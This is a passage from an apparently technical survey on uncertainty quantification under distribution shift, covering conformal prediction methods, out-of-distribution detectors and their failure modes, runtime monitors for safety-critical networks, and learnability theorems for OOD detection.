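If the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data is at most 0.05, calibrating for 95 per cent coverage guarantees 90 per cent on the new data. If the distance might be 0.1 or more, the same guarantee requires calibrating for 100 per cent, which means including every class in every set. Other measures of distance can give less extreme results, but every method of this kind needs an upper limit on the distance, which developers can't get from unlabelled inputs. The guarantee is false if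 they set the limit too low, while setting it too high makes the sets too large to be useful. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, criticise such worst-case methods for producing excessively large sets.

### Optimal transport and Wasserstein distance

Correia and Louizos look for better calibration weights using unlabelled data, without assuming a particular type of shift. A classifier scores every class, so the unknown score of the true class must lie between the smallest and largest scores. Over many new images, the distributions of these smallest and largest scores bound the unknown distribution of true-class scores. The researchers use these bounds to derive an upper limit on the coverage gap, averaged over all possible coverage targets, and choose the weights that minimise this limit. The derivation uses optimal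 transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

A second version replaces the two extremes with the score of a class drawn at random and the score of a class drawn using the classifier's own probabilities. These usually enclose the true scores as well, but nothing guarantees it. The results on corrupted ImageNet photographs, with a target of 90 per cent, were as follows:

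| Method | Coverage, lightest grade | Classes per set | Coverage, heaviest grade | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79% | 2.7 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Estimated density ratio | 84% | 5.3 | 48% | 29 |
| Optimal transport, extremes | 93% | 18 | 75% | 151 |
| Optimal transport, drawn classes | 95% | 29 | 84% | 266 |
| Calibration on labelled corrupted images | 90% | 11 | 90% | 339 |

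Both versions improve coverage a great deal, but neither reliably reaches the target. With drawn classes, the sets are nearly three times as large as necessary under light corruption, yet miss 16 per cent of the correct classes under heavy corruption. Without labels, a user couldn't tell which of these errors was happening. Correia and Louizos describe their limit on the gap as fairly loose when the type of shift is unknown. They also warn that the correction can make coverage less accurate when there is little shift.

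Another method enlarges the prediction sets when the classifier's probabilities become more spread out. Its coverage was 86 per cent at the heaviest grade, but only 31 per cent when the class frequencies changed as well. It did better than optimal transport on photographs from wildlife cameras, so which method does better also depends on the shift.

Xu and colleagues study regression and use the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores. Total variation measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, while Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far it moves. On five of six datasets, Wasserstein distance tracked the average coverage gap more closely than total variation did.

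One method trains the model on data from several sources and penalises differences in its scores between them, then applies importance weights. On data about aircraft noise, traffic speeds and epidemics, it reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2 per cent on average, with prediction sets 37 per cent smaller than those of a worst-case method. On one of the traffic datasets, importance weights alone gave worse coverage than no correction. The method assumes that the new data are a mixture of the training sources in unknown proportions. A recogniser trained in deserts and forests could therefore be used where the two are mixed, but the results don't establish what its coverage would be in a city.

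### Online methods

An online method corrects its sets as it learns the true answers. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) replaces the fixed error rate α with a value that changes after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With a target error rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, making the next set larger, while each success raises αₜ by 0.001, making the next set smaller. These adjustments cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes.

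The long-run guarantee doesn't require exchangeability or any other assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. If αₜ falls below zero, the next set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so αₜ never falls below −0.01. If it starts at 0.1, it can drop by at most 0.11. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the predictions by at most 0.11 / 0.01, or 11. The first 1,000 predictions therefore include at most 111 misses.

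This is a strong result, but it depends on learning the correct answer after every prediction. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts faster by also revising how past data enter the calculation, but its proof still uses the record of which prediction sets contained the true outcome. This feedback is not always available. A power company soon learns how much electricity it transferred, but a weapon's operators may never find out what kind of vehicle they destroyed.

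A long-run average also allows periods of poor coverage. Starting from 0.1, αₜ may need 12 misses in a row after a sudden change before the sets contain every class. A method that returned every class nine times and an empty set the tenth time would also have 90 per cent coverage, but it would be useless. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift, but turning these bounds into statements about coverage requires an assumption about how smoothly coverage varies with αₜ. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much the long-run requirement adds to the cumulative error of online predictions.

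### Coverage for every class

Average coverage can also hide classes that the prediction sets nearly always miss. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* measures this on videos of human actions and on images, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The next table compares a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class, both calibrated on old data only. Each cell gives the single-threshold result first.

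| Change in the data | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 88%, 88% | 70%, 77% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Actions, new camera angle | 92%, 93% | 80%, 88% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| Actions, different dataset and sensor | 50%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 84%, 82% | 39%, 67% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Household objects, clip art to photographs | 98%, 97% | 19%, 86% | 1.6, 3.3 |
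| 345 kinds of object, sketches to photographs | 97%, 95% | 46%, 62% | 4.9, 13.9 |

The household objects are the most worrying case, because a user who checked only the average would think the system was doing better than promised. Separate thresholds greatly improved the worst class among the household objects, but did almost nothing for the actions recorded with a different sensor. On the sketches, they raised the worst class but lowered the average of the worst tenth of classes from 87 to 78 per cent. A developer can't use the old thresholds alone to predict which of these results to expect.

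The paper then proves that, under unrestricted shift, no rule without new labels can both cover every class and keep its sets as small as possible. The proof again compares two worlds with identical inputs. Suppose 10 per cent of vehicles are familiar-looking launchers and another 10 per cent have an unfamiliar shape. In one world the unfamiliar vehicles are all launchers, so they make up half of all launchers. To cover 90 per cent of launchers, a rule has to include "launcher" in the sets of at least 80 per cent of the unfamiliar vehicles. In the other world none of the unfamiliar vehicles is a launcher, but the rule has to give the same sets, so at least 8 per cent of all sets contain "launcher" unnecessarily. A rule can avoid this only by covering fewer than 90 per cent of launchers in the first world.

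The theorem does not rule out methods that assume a particular kind of shift. Under pure label shift, for example, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so thresholds set separately for each class on old data still work. In a simulation of label shift, these thresholds kept coverage of the worst-covered class at about 89 per cent, while weights designed for covariate shift let it fall to between 80 and 87 per cent.

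Without such a restriction, the remedy is an audit, in which people label some of the new data and set the thresholds from them. The paper's version raises each threshold above its usual value, so that with 95 per cent probability every class has at least 90 per cent coverage. The number of labels required is on the order of

K log K / ε²

where K is the number of classes and ε is the largest acceptable error in any threshold. Halving ε takes about four times as many labels. The factor K arises because each class needs its own examples, and the logarithm because all the thresholds must be accurate at once. In the worst case, no procedure that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do with a smaller order of labels. The proof doesn't cover procedures that decide as they go along which examples to label.

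If a class has too few labels, the audit can't justify any finite threshold for it and includes the class in every prediction set. The probability that all m labelled scores from a class lie below its true threshold is 0.9ᵐ. With 60 classes, the audit requires this probability to be at most 0.05 / (2 × 60), so it needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 altogether.

Even then the sets are large. On the actions of new people, the audit's sets were 4.4 times the size of those from ordinary per-class thresholds based on the same labels when each class had 79 labels, and 2.3 times the size when each had 149. The ordinary thresholds don't offer the same assurance for all classes together, and with fewer than about 42 labels per class, they covered the worst tenth of classes less well than thresholds from the old data did.

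*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model on labelled new data to predict when the classifier will fail. The method guarantees coverage on average or within groups that the audit defines, but not for every class.

An audit needs more labelled examples when some classes are rare, because auditors usually can't choose how many examples of each class they get. In a simulation with 345 classes, the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, and the auditors labelled examples as they arrived. They labelled 31,395 examples, which would have been enough for every class if the classes had been equally common. On average, 59 per cent of the classes still had no finite threshold.

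## How out-of-distribution detectors work and where they fail

Audits take time, and a system in use has to handle inputs one by one. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score that should be high if the input comes from the training distribution and low if it doesn't. The detector needs no labels for the new inputs. The system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. With a perfect detector, overconfidence on OOD inputs would matter much less, because the system would answer only on the kind of data its developers had tested.

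### The main families

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores, not their overall level, so some later detectors use the raw scores directly. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 4.07, while raw scores of −96, −99 and −100 give −95.93, although the confidence is 0.94 in both cases.

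Other detectors measure distances between features, the numbers in the network's last internal layer. The Mahalanobis distance from an input's features f to the average features μ of a class is

D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where the matrix Σ records how much the features vary, and vary together, within classes. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 in the first counts as a distance of 5, but the same difference in the second counts as only 0.5. Nearest-neighbour detectors instead use the distance to one of the closest training examples, say the tenth closest.

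Outlier exposure trains the network to have low confidence on miscellaneous images, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise. Ensembles and Bayesian methods treat disagreement between several versions of a classifier as a warning sign. Generative models estimate the probability density of familiar inputs, and the detector flags inputs where that density is low.

### AUROC and FPR@95

One of the two measures researchers use to compare detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 88 per cent success rate that Pearce and colleagues found for softmax confidence was an AUROC of 0.88.

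FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so lower is better.

Results with almost the same AUROC can have very different FPR@95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong image classifier, EVA02-L, on many collections of out-of-distribution images, using the best of 21 detectors for each collection and measure. On two of the collections, AUROC was 0.84 and 0.83, but FPR@95 was 65 per cent and 48 per cent respectively. FPR@95 is more informative for anyone who has to set a threshold and act on it.

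Neither measure depends on how common foreign inputs are, although the risk to a user does. With an FPR@95 of 60 per cent, a detector that receives 900 familiar vehicles and 100 foreign ones accepts 855 familiar and 60 foreign vehicles, so about 7 per cent of the vehicles it accepts are foreign. If half of the 1,000 vehicles are foreign, it accepts 475 familiar and 300 foreign vehicles, and the foreign share rises to 39 per cent.

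### Uncertain or unusual is not the same as foreign

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither confidence nor feature distance measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which familiar class to choose, and feature distance reflects how unusual the input's features are. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from dogs, and a dog may happen to have the features that the network associates with trucks.

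In one experiment, a small network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy. Mahalanobis distance, used to detect dogs as out-of-distribution, gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two overlapped almost completely.

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and foreign features. Real detectors don't have labels for the foreign inputs they will receive, so the researchers treat this "oracle" as the best possible detector and the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error. The familiar images came from ImageNet and the foreign ones from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The error was over 5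 per cent even for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a linear oracle can't use a curved boundary, which might separate the features better. But the figure may also be too optimistic. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) found that linear detectors fitted in a similar way partly learn to recognise the particular foreign collection they were trained on. With ImageNet as the familiar data, AUROC was 98.9 per cent when the foreign training and test images came from the same collection, and 91.7 per cent when the test collection was new. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it fell from 94.5 to 74.7 per cent, below the 80.8 per cent of a detector that had used no foreign images.

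Another problem with feature distances is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of foreign input. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to select the most useful directions among the features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the selection that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting textures and wildlife. So a developer would need to know in advance what the foreign inputs will be.

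A network's confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which can lower confidence because more than one label could apply. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also about as confident on photographs of striped patterns, which belong to none of the classes, as on familiar images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5 per cent, and three related scores also averaged above 60 per cent.

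The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on image captions, a different source from its training data. FPR@95 was between 95 and 96 per cent, no better than that of a detector that accepted 95 per cent of all inputs at random. But the task was the same, so the model could still have answered many of the questions correctly.

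### Remedies and their costs

Outlier exposure made Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers it was trained on. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10 per cent, on images that included corrupted and newly collected pictures of familiar classes, which a good classifier should still recognise. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images.

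An explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Training on more data from familiar classes can make Bayesian detectors worse. These detectors flag inputs on which plausible versions of the classifier disagree, and more data leaves fewer plausible versions. The variance of an estimated weight is typically inversely proportional to the amount of data. In the earlier Bayesian example, a variance of 1 capped confidence far from the data at 0.96. Ten times as much data would cut the variance to about 0.1 and raise the cap to 0.99996, even if every new example came from a familiar class. With unlimited data, the disagreement would vanish even on foreign inputs.

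Li and colleagues observed this effect in a Bayesian final layer that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary network. The experiment did not include ensembles, but the argument also applies to them to the extent that they approximate the same distribution over weights. Separately trained networks may keep disagreeing anyway, so the effect may be weaker in ensembles.

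Ensembles had already done badly on medical records. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The study multiplied one of each patient's recorded values by up to 10,000. Most of the uncertainty methods, including ordinary ensembles, did worse than chance at detecting the altered records, which fits the ReLU theorem. The study also left groups of patients, such as those with a particular diagnosis, out of the training data. No method recognised any of these groups as new except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

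### Why low density does not mean foreign

Two simple models of the inputs themselves did much better on the corrupted medical records. A generative model may therefore seem the obvious solution, since it estimates how probable an input is among familiar data. But the probability that an input is foreign also depends on how common such inputs are elsewhere:

P(foreign | x) = πq(x) / [πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)]

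Here p and q are the densities of familiar and foreign inputs, and π is the fraction of all inputs that are foreign. A generative model of the training data estimates only p.

Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar data, so a density detector gives them the same score. But if familiar and foreign inputs are equally common, 2 has a 0.88 probability of being foreign, and −2 has a probability of 0.002.

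In this example, a worse model of the familiar data makes a better detector. The correct model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. If its centre moves far to the left, it fits the data very badly, but its density falls steadily as x increases. Larger inputs are more likely to be foreign, so this puts the inputs in the right order and raises the AUROC to 0.92, the highest possible in this example. A developer who didn't know where the foreign inputs lay could just as easily move the centre the wrong way.

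Something similar happened with real features. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It failed badly on photographs of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never training on them.

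Density also depends on how finely a model divides the data. Suppose the familiar images show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that tracks individual breeds would give each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so a detector would rate ordinary dogs as far more unusual than cats. Tracking only "dog" and "cat" would avoid this problem, but it requires someone to decide that breeds don't matter.

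### Easy and hard foreign inputs

Detectors can still be useful, especially for far-OOD inputs, which look very different from the training data. Near-OOD inputs, such as new classes that resemble the old ones, are much harder. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for both kinds, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, and the table gives FPR@95 for four of the detectors it covers. ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the scores, and ViM combines the raw scores with parts of the features that barely affect those scores.

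| Detector | Textures (far) | iNaturalist wildlife (far) | NINCO (near) | SSB-hard (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| ReAct | 30% | 17% | 56% | 78% |
| ViM | 11% | 31% | 62% | 80% |

ViM was by far the best of the four on textures but worse than plain confidence on both near collections. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports similar figures for SSB-hard, where four detectors on a standard network accepted 68 to 81 per cent of the foreign images.

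Broad pretraining helps a great deal. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 1.2 per cent on photographs of plants, 17 per cent on NINCO and 33 per cent on SSB-hard, using the best detector for each collection. A user should expect somewhat worse results, since they wouldn't know beforehand which of the 21 detectors would do best. Pretraining may also have included the objects treated as out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues saw a sharp improvement on ImageNet-OOD in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come. A model would not have that advantage with an enemy vehicle that entered service after pretraining.

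Even the strongest models do poorly on harder images. Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set that, according to expert annotators, show objects outside all 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L's best detector wrongly accepted 65 per cent of these images, and the lowest rate for any ordinary classifier was 64 per cent. The images are unusually difficult, since human labellers had already mislabelled them, but an army that disguises its vehicles is also trying to make them hard to identify.

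Newer detectors perform better on average but don't solve the problem. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits an input's features into the part that determines the raw score of the predicted class and the remainder. It then checks whether the remainder points in the usual direction for that class, and adds the result to the energy score. This can catch an out-of-distribution input that gets a high class score, but only if the remainder is unusual.

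Across five combinations of network and training data, CORE had the highest average AUROC of 17 detectors, at 84.9 per cent, but its FPR@95 still averaged 59 per cent. Its performance was fairly consistent, whereas ASH, which sets small features to zero, had an AUROC of 81 per cent on one network and 37 per cent, worse than guessing, on another. Yang and colleagues conclude that users have no principled way to choose among the existing detectors without knowing which out-of-distribution inputs they will encounter.

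Vision-language models allow a different approach, because developers can describe foreign objects in words. The detector compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names, then calculates the familiar classes' share of the total similarity. This is closer to the formula for P(foreign | x), since it compares a foreign explanation with a familiar one. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best model had an FPR@95 of 51 per cent with about 19,600 names that a language model suggested. This fell to 6 per cent when they supplied the true names of the foreign objects.

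The model's features therefore contained enough information to reject most of these images, but the model lacked the right list of alternatives. A military developer could list every vehicle in the published catalogues, which would probably help, but the list would omit secret and improvised vehicles.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a detector that identified every out-of-distribution input would accept some wrong answers to in-distribution inputs and reject some correct answers to out-of-distribution ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured both effects by using each image's known origin to simulate a perfect detector.

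One study ran 54 tests of a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every familiar one. The tests covered new classes, covariate shift and deliberate attacks. With new classes, every answer to an out-of-distribution image is wrong by definition, so the detector rejected only wrong answers. But in most of these tests it still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

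Guérin and colleagues tested one network that was 93.7 per cent accurate on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and 80.4 per cent accurate when the photographs were twice as bright. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the normal photographs and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 1,000 bright photographs, which would stop the 196 errors but also discard 804 correct answers, and it would miss the 63 errors on normal photographs. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many of the classifier's errors it catches, and found that the best monitor by that test was not always the best at detecting OOD inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also reports that methods designed for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting errors.

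*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) proposes two scores, one to reject foreign inputs and another to reject probable errors on familiar ones, and accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds. This improved reliability clearly for far-OOD inputs but only marginally for near-OOD ones. One of the paper's two measures of success also uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on labelled test data, which a deployed system doesn't have.

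*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned range. The second, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, checks simple properties of the image, such as brightness. The third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 simulated images.

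| Monitor | Errors stopped, share of all images | Correct outputs blocked, share of all images | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

If the OOD monitor had rejected the same number of images at random, about 20 per cent of those would have been errors, so it was hardly better than chance at finding errors. A more sophisticated detector might have done better than this very simple one. The monitor of internal values was clearly more selective, but it missed four-fifths of the errors.

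The ranking of the monitors reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images and the OOD monitor rejected every one of them. The monitor of internal values stopped errors on only 5 per cent of images, probably because the noise had distorted those values too. Under the lightest noise, the OOD monitor still rejected nearly all the images, although the network was right on 68 per cent of them. The researchers recommend using the monitors in sequence, but judge that they block too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

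## When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

Each detector in the experiments did well on some foreign inputs and badly on others. Theorems prove that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of foreign input, which experiments can't establish because they test only particular designs. The theorems also identify assumptions under which some algorithm can succeed.

### The learning problem

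Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the problem using pairs of distributions, one familiar and one foreign. The learner receives labelled examples from the familiar distribution only. In use, inputs come from both, and foreign inputs make up an unknown share α. The learner knows which pairs are possible but not which one it faces. It has to produce a classifier that gives familiar inputs their correct class and rejects foreign ones. The classifier's error is

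error = (1 − α) × E_in + α × E_out

where E_in is the fraction of familiar inputs that it rejects or misclassifies, and E_out is the fraction of foreign inputs that it accepts. If E_in is 4 per cent and E_out is 30 per cent, the error is 6.6 per cent when a tenth of the inputs are foreign and 17 per cent when half are.

Detection is learnable for a family of pairs if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for every pair in the family and every share α. The number of examples needed must not depend on the pair. The lowest possible error is the lowest that any classifier of the kind in use can reach, so the error may be high even when detection is learnable.

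Ordinary supervised learning is much easier than OOD detection. A two-class problem is learnable for every distribution of the data if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the set can divide into two groups in every possible way. This works because the training examples come from the same distribution as the test examples and so represent both classes, whereas in OOD detection the training data contains no examples of one class.

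This difficulty long predates deep learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats detection with a single familiar class as learning from positive examples alone, a problem Natarajan studied in 1987. He remarked that if the distribution can be arbitrary, one can force any learner to err with probability approaching 1.

### Overlap between familiar and foreign data

Fang and colleagues begin with a condition that every learnable family must satisfy. The training data contain no foreign inputs, so the learner's classifier can't depend on α. The error of a fixed classifier, plotted against α, is a straight line. If the learner gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error at every share, then the lowest possible error must also follow a straight line:

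lowest error at share α = (1 − α) × lowest E_in + α × lowest E_out

This is called the linear condition. It holds exactly when a single classifier can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

Overlap between the two distributions can violate the condition. In the simplest case, every input, familiar or foreign, is the same picture. Accepting the picture makes E_in zero and rejecting it makes E_out zero, so the linear condition would require an error of zero at every share α of foreign inputs. But accepting gives an error of α and rejecting gives 1 − α. The best choice is to accept if a tenth of the inputs are foreign and to reject if nine-tenths are, with an error of 0.1 either way. A learner that doesn't know the share can't tell which to choose, and even tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5 in both cases.

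Fang and colleagues use this construction to prove that detection isn't learnable for the family of all pairs. The proof requires only that two of the available classifiers disagree about whether to accept at least one input. They also prove that when there is a single familiar class, any overlap makes detection unlearnable for common neural-network detectors. They conjecture that some overlapping cases are learnable when there are several familiar classes.

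Part of the problem is the unknown share of foreign inputs. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which measures how well a learner ranks familiar inputs above foreign ones and doesn't depend on that share. Suppose familiar inputs take two values, A and B, equally often, and foreign inputs are either all A or all B. If they are all A, ranking B as more familiar gives an AUROC of 0.75, the highest possible. If they are all B, the same ranking gives 0.25. The training data are identical in the two cases, and a learner that ranks A and B equally gets 0.5 in both.

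*GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar limit for fixed detectors. For any detector and any familiar distribution, some foreign distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. For example, a detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs will also accept 95 per cent of inputs from some foreign distribution.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related result by Zhang and colleagues for detectors that reduce each input to one score. Suppose the score is the input's distance from zero, and familiar inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Foreign inputs with the same distances, but all on the positive side, have the same distribution of scores, so a detector that rejects 5 per cent of familiar inputs will also reject 5 per cent of the foreign ones.

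A network can also create overlap that isn't in the original data, as happened with cats and dogs in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The overlapping case then applies to any detector that receives only the network's features.

### Classifiers of limited capacity

Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, detection is still not learnable for the family of all such pairs of distributions if the classifiers have a finite VC dimension. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet this condition. The theorem also requires that every input is rejected by at least one classifier, and that there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier can accept.

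An example with three inputs, at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, shows why. Each classifier accepts one interval and rejects everything else. Familiar inputs are split equally between 1 and 3, and all foreign inputs are at 2. Accepting everything from 1 to 3 makes E_in zero, and accepting only 1 makes E_out zero. No classifier makes both zero, because any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2. If half of the inputs are foreign, the linear condition requires the lowest possible error to be zero, but it is 0.25, which comes from accepting only 1 or only 3.

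The general proof is similar. A class of classifiers can't produce every pattern of acceptance and rejection on a set of inputs larger than its VC dimension. Fang and colleagues take a pattern the class can't produce and place familiar data on the inputs it would accept and foreign data on the inputs it would reject. For each foreign input, some classifier in the class can reject it, but the learner doesn't know which foreign inputs will occur. It would therefore need a classifier that accepts all the familiar inputs and rejects all the foreign ones, which is the pattern the class can't produce.

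### Where Fang and colleagues find that learning is possible

More capacity solves the problem if the number of possible inputs is finite and the two distributions don't overlap. The learner can accept only the inputs that appeared in training and reject all others. It then never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and it rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows. This requires a hypothesis class that contains practically every pattern of acceptance and rejection. Fang and colleagues prove that, when the distributions don't overlap, sufficiently large fully connected networks can learn detection if the number of possible inputs is finite but not if it is infinite.

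Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many for this to help much. A lemma in the paper implies that, with r possible inputs and n training examples, familiar inputs not yet seen make up on average at most r / (2.718n) of the familiar data. For this limit to be 1 per cent, n must be about 37 times r. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values. Real pictures are a tiny part of that number, but a detector that recognised only exact copies of its training pictures would still reject nearly every new photograph.

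If only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution and any margin, however small, one classifier must come within that margin of the best result on the familiar data and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them. The condition is necessary because the learner can't tell from familiar data which foreign distribution it will face. It is sufficient because the learner can use its training data to identify the familiar distribution and return a classifier prepared for it.

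The proof assumes that somebody knows, before training, the list of familiar distributions and the foreign data that may accompany each one. Fang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that developers have only a finite number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the number of datasets developers have doesn't limit which distributions a system can encounter in use.

They also prove that detection can be learned when the data fill a known region and their density is neither very high nor very low anywhere in it. The learner must choose from a class of classifiers with limited capacity, at least one of which separates familiar from foreign data perfectly. It chooses the classifier that rejects as much of the region as possible while getting every training example right. With enough examples, this classifier accepts nearly all the familiar part. It also accepts no more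 of the region in total than the perfect classifier does, so very little of what it accepts can be foreign. The density assumption prevents foreign data from concentrating in that small foreign part. This assumption could easily fail if an enemy introduced one new type of vehicle, because pictures of that vehicle might occupy only a tiny part of the region.

### Why separate data are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study the case where the classifier may accept any set of inputs, so limited capacity can't cause a failure. They also ignore which familiar class an input belongs to and consider only whether the learner accepts or rejects it. If familiar and foreign data don't overlap, this simplification loses little, because a developer can combine a good detector with a good classifier.

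When familiar and foreign data overlap, running a detector and then a classifier can do worse than choosing between the familiar classes and rejection in a single decision. In one of the paper's examples, two familiar classes and the foreign data all have the same distribution, and 40 per cent of inputs are foreign. A detector that acts first accepts every input, because 60 per cent are familiar. The classifier then has to guess between the two classes, so only 30 per cent of the final answers are right. Rejecting every input would be right 40 per cent of the time.

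Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, as in Fang and colleagues' definition, a fixed number of examples is enough for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner can draw as many familiar examples as it needs, provided it eventually stops and meets the same standard. That number can vary from pair to pair, with no upper limit across the family.

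They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs isn't enough for either kind. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a learner trains on 1,000 examples. In a second case, the familiar inputs have a gap one-millionth wide, and all foreign inputs are at a single point inside it. The chance that any of the learner's examples falls in that gap is at most 0.1 per cent, so its training data almost always fit both cases.

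If the learner accepts a typical point with probability p, its error is about (1 − α)(1 − p) in the world without a gap, where it rejects familiar inputs, and about αp in the world with a gap, where it accepts foreign ones. Both errors equal α(1 − α) when p = 1 − α. With equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs, every learner therefore has an expected error of at least 25 per cent in some world, although a perfect detector exists in each. A learner that draws a million examples has the same problem when the gap is a thousand times narrower.

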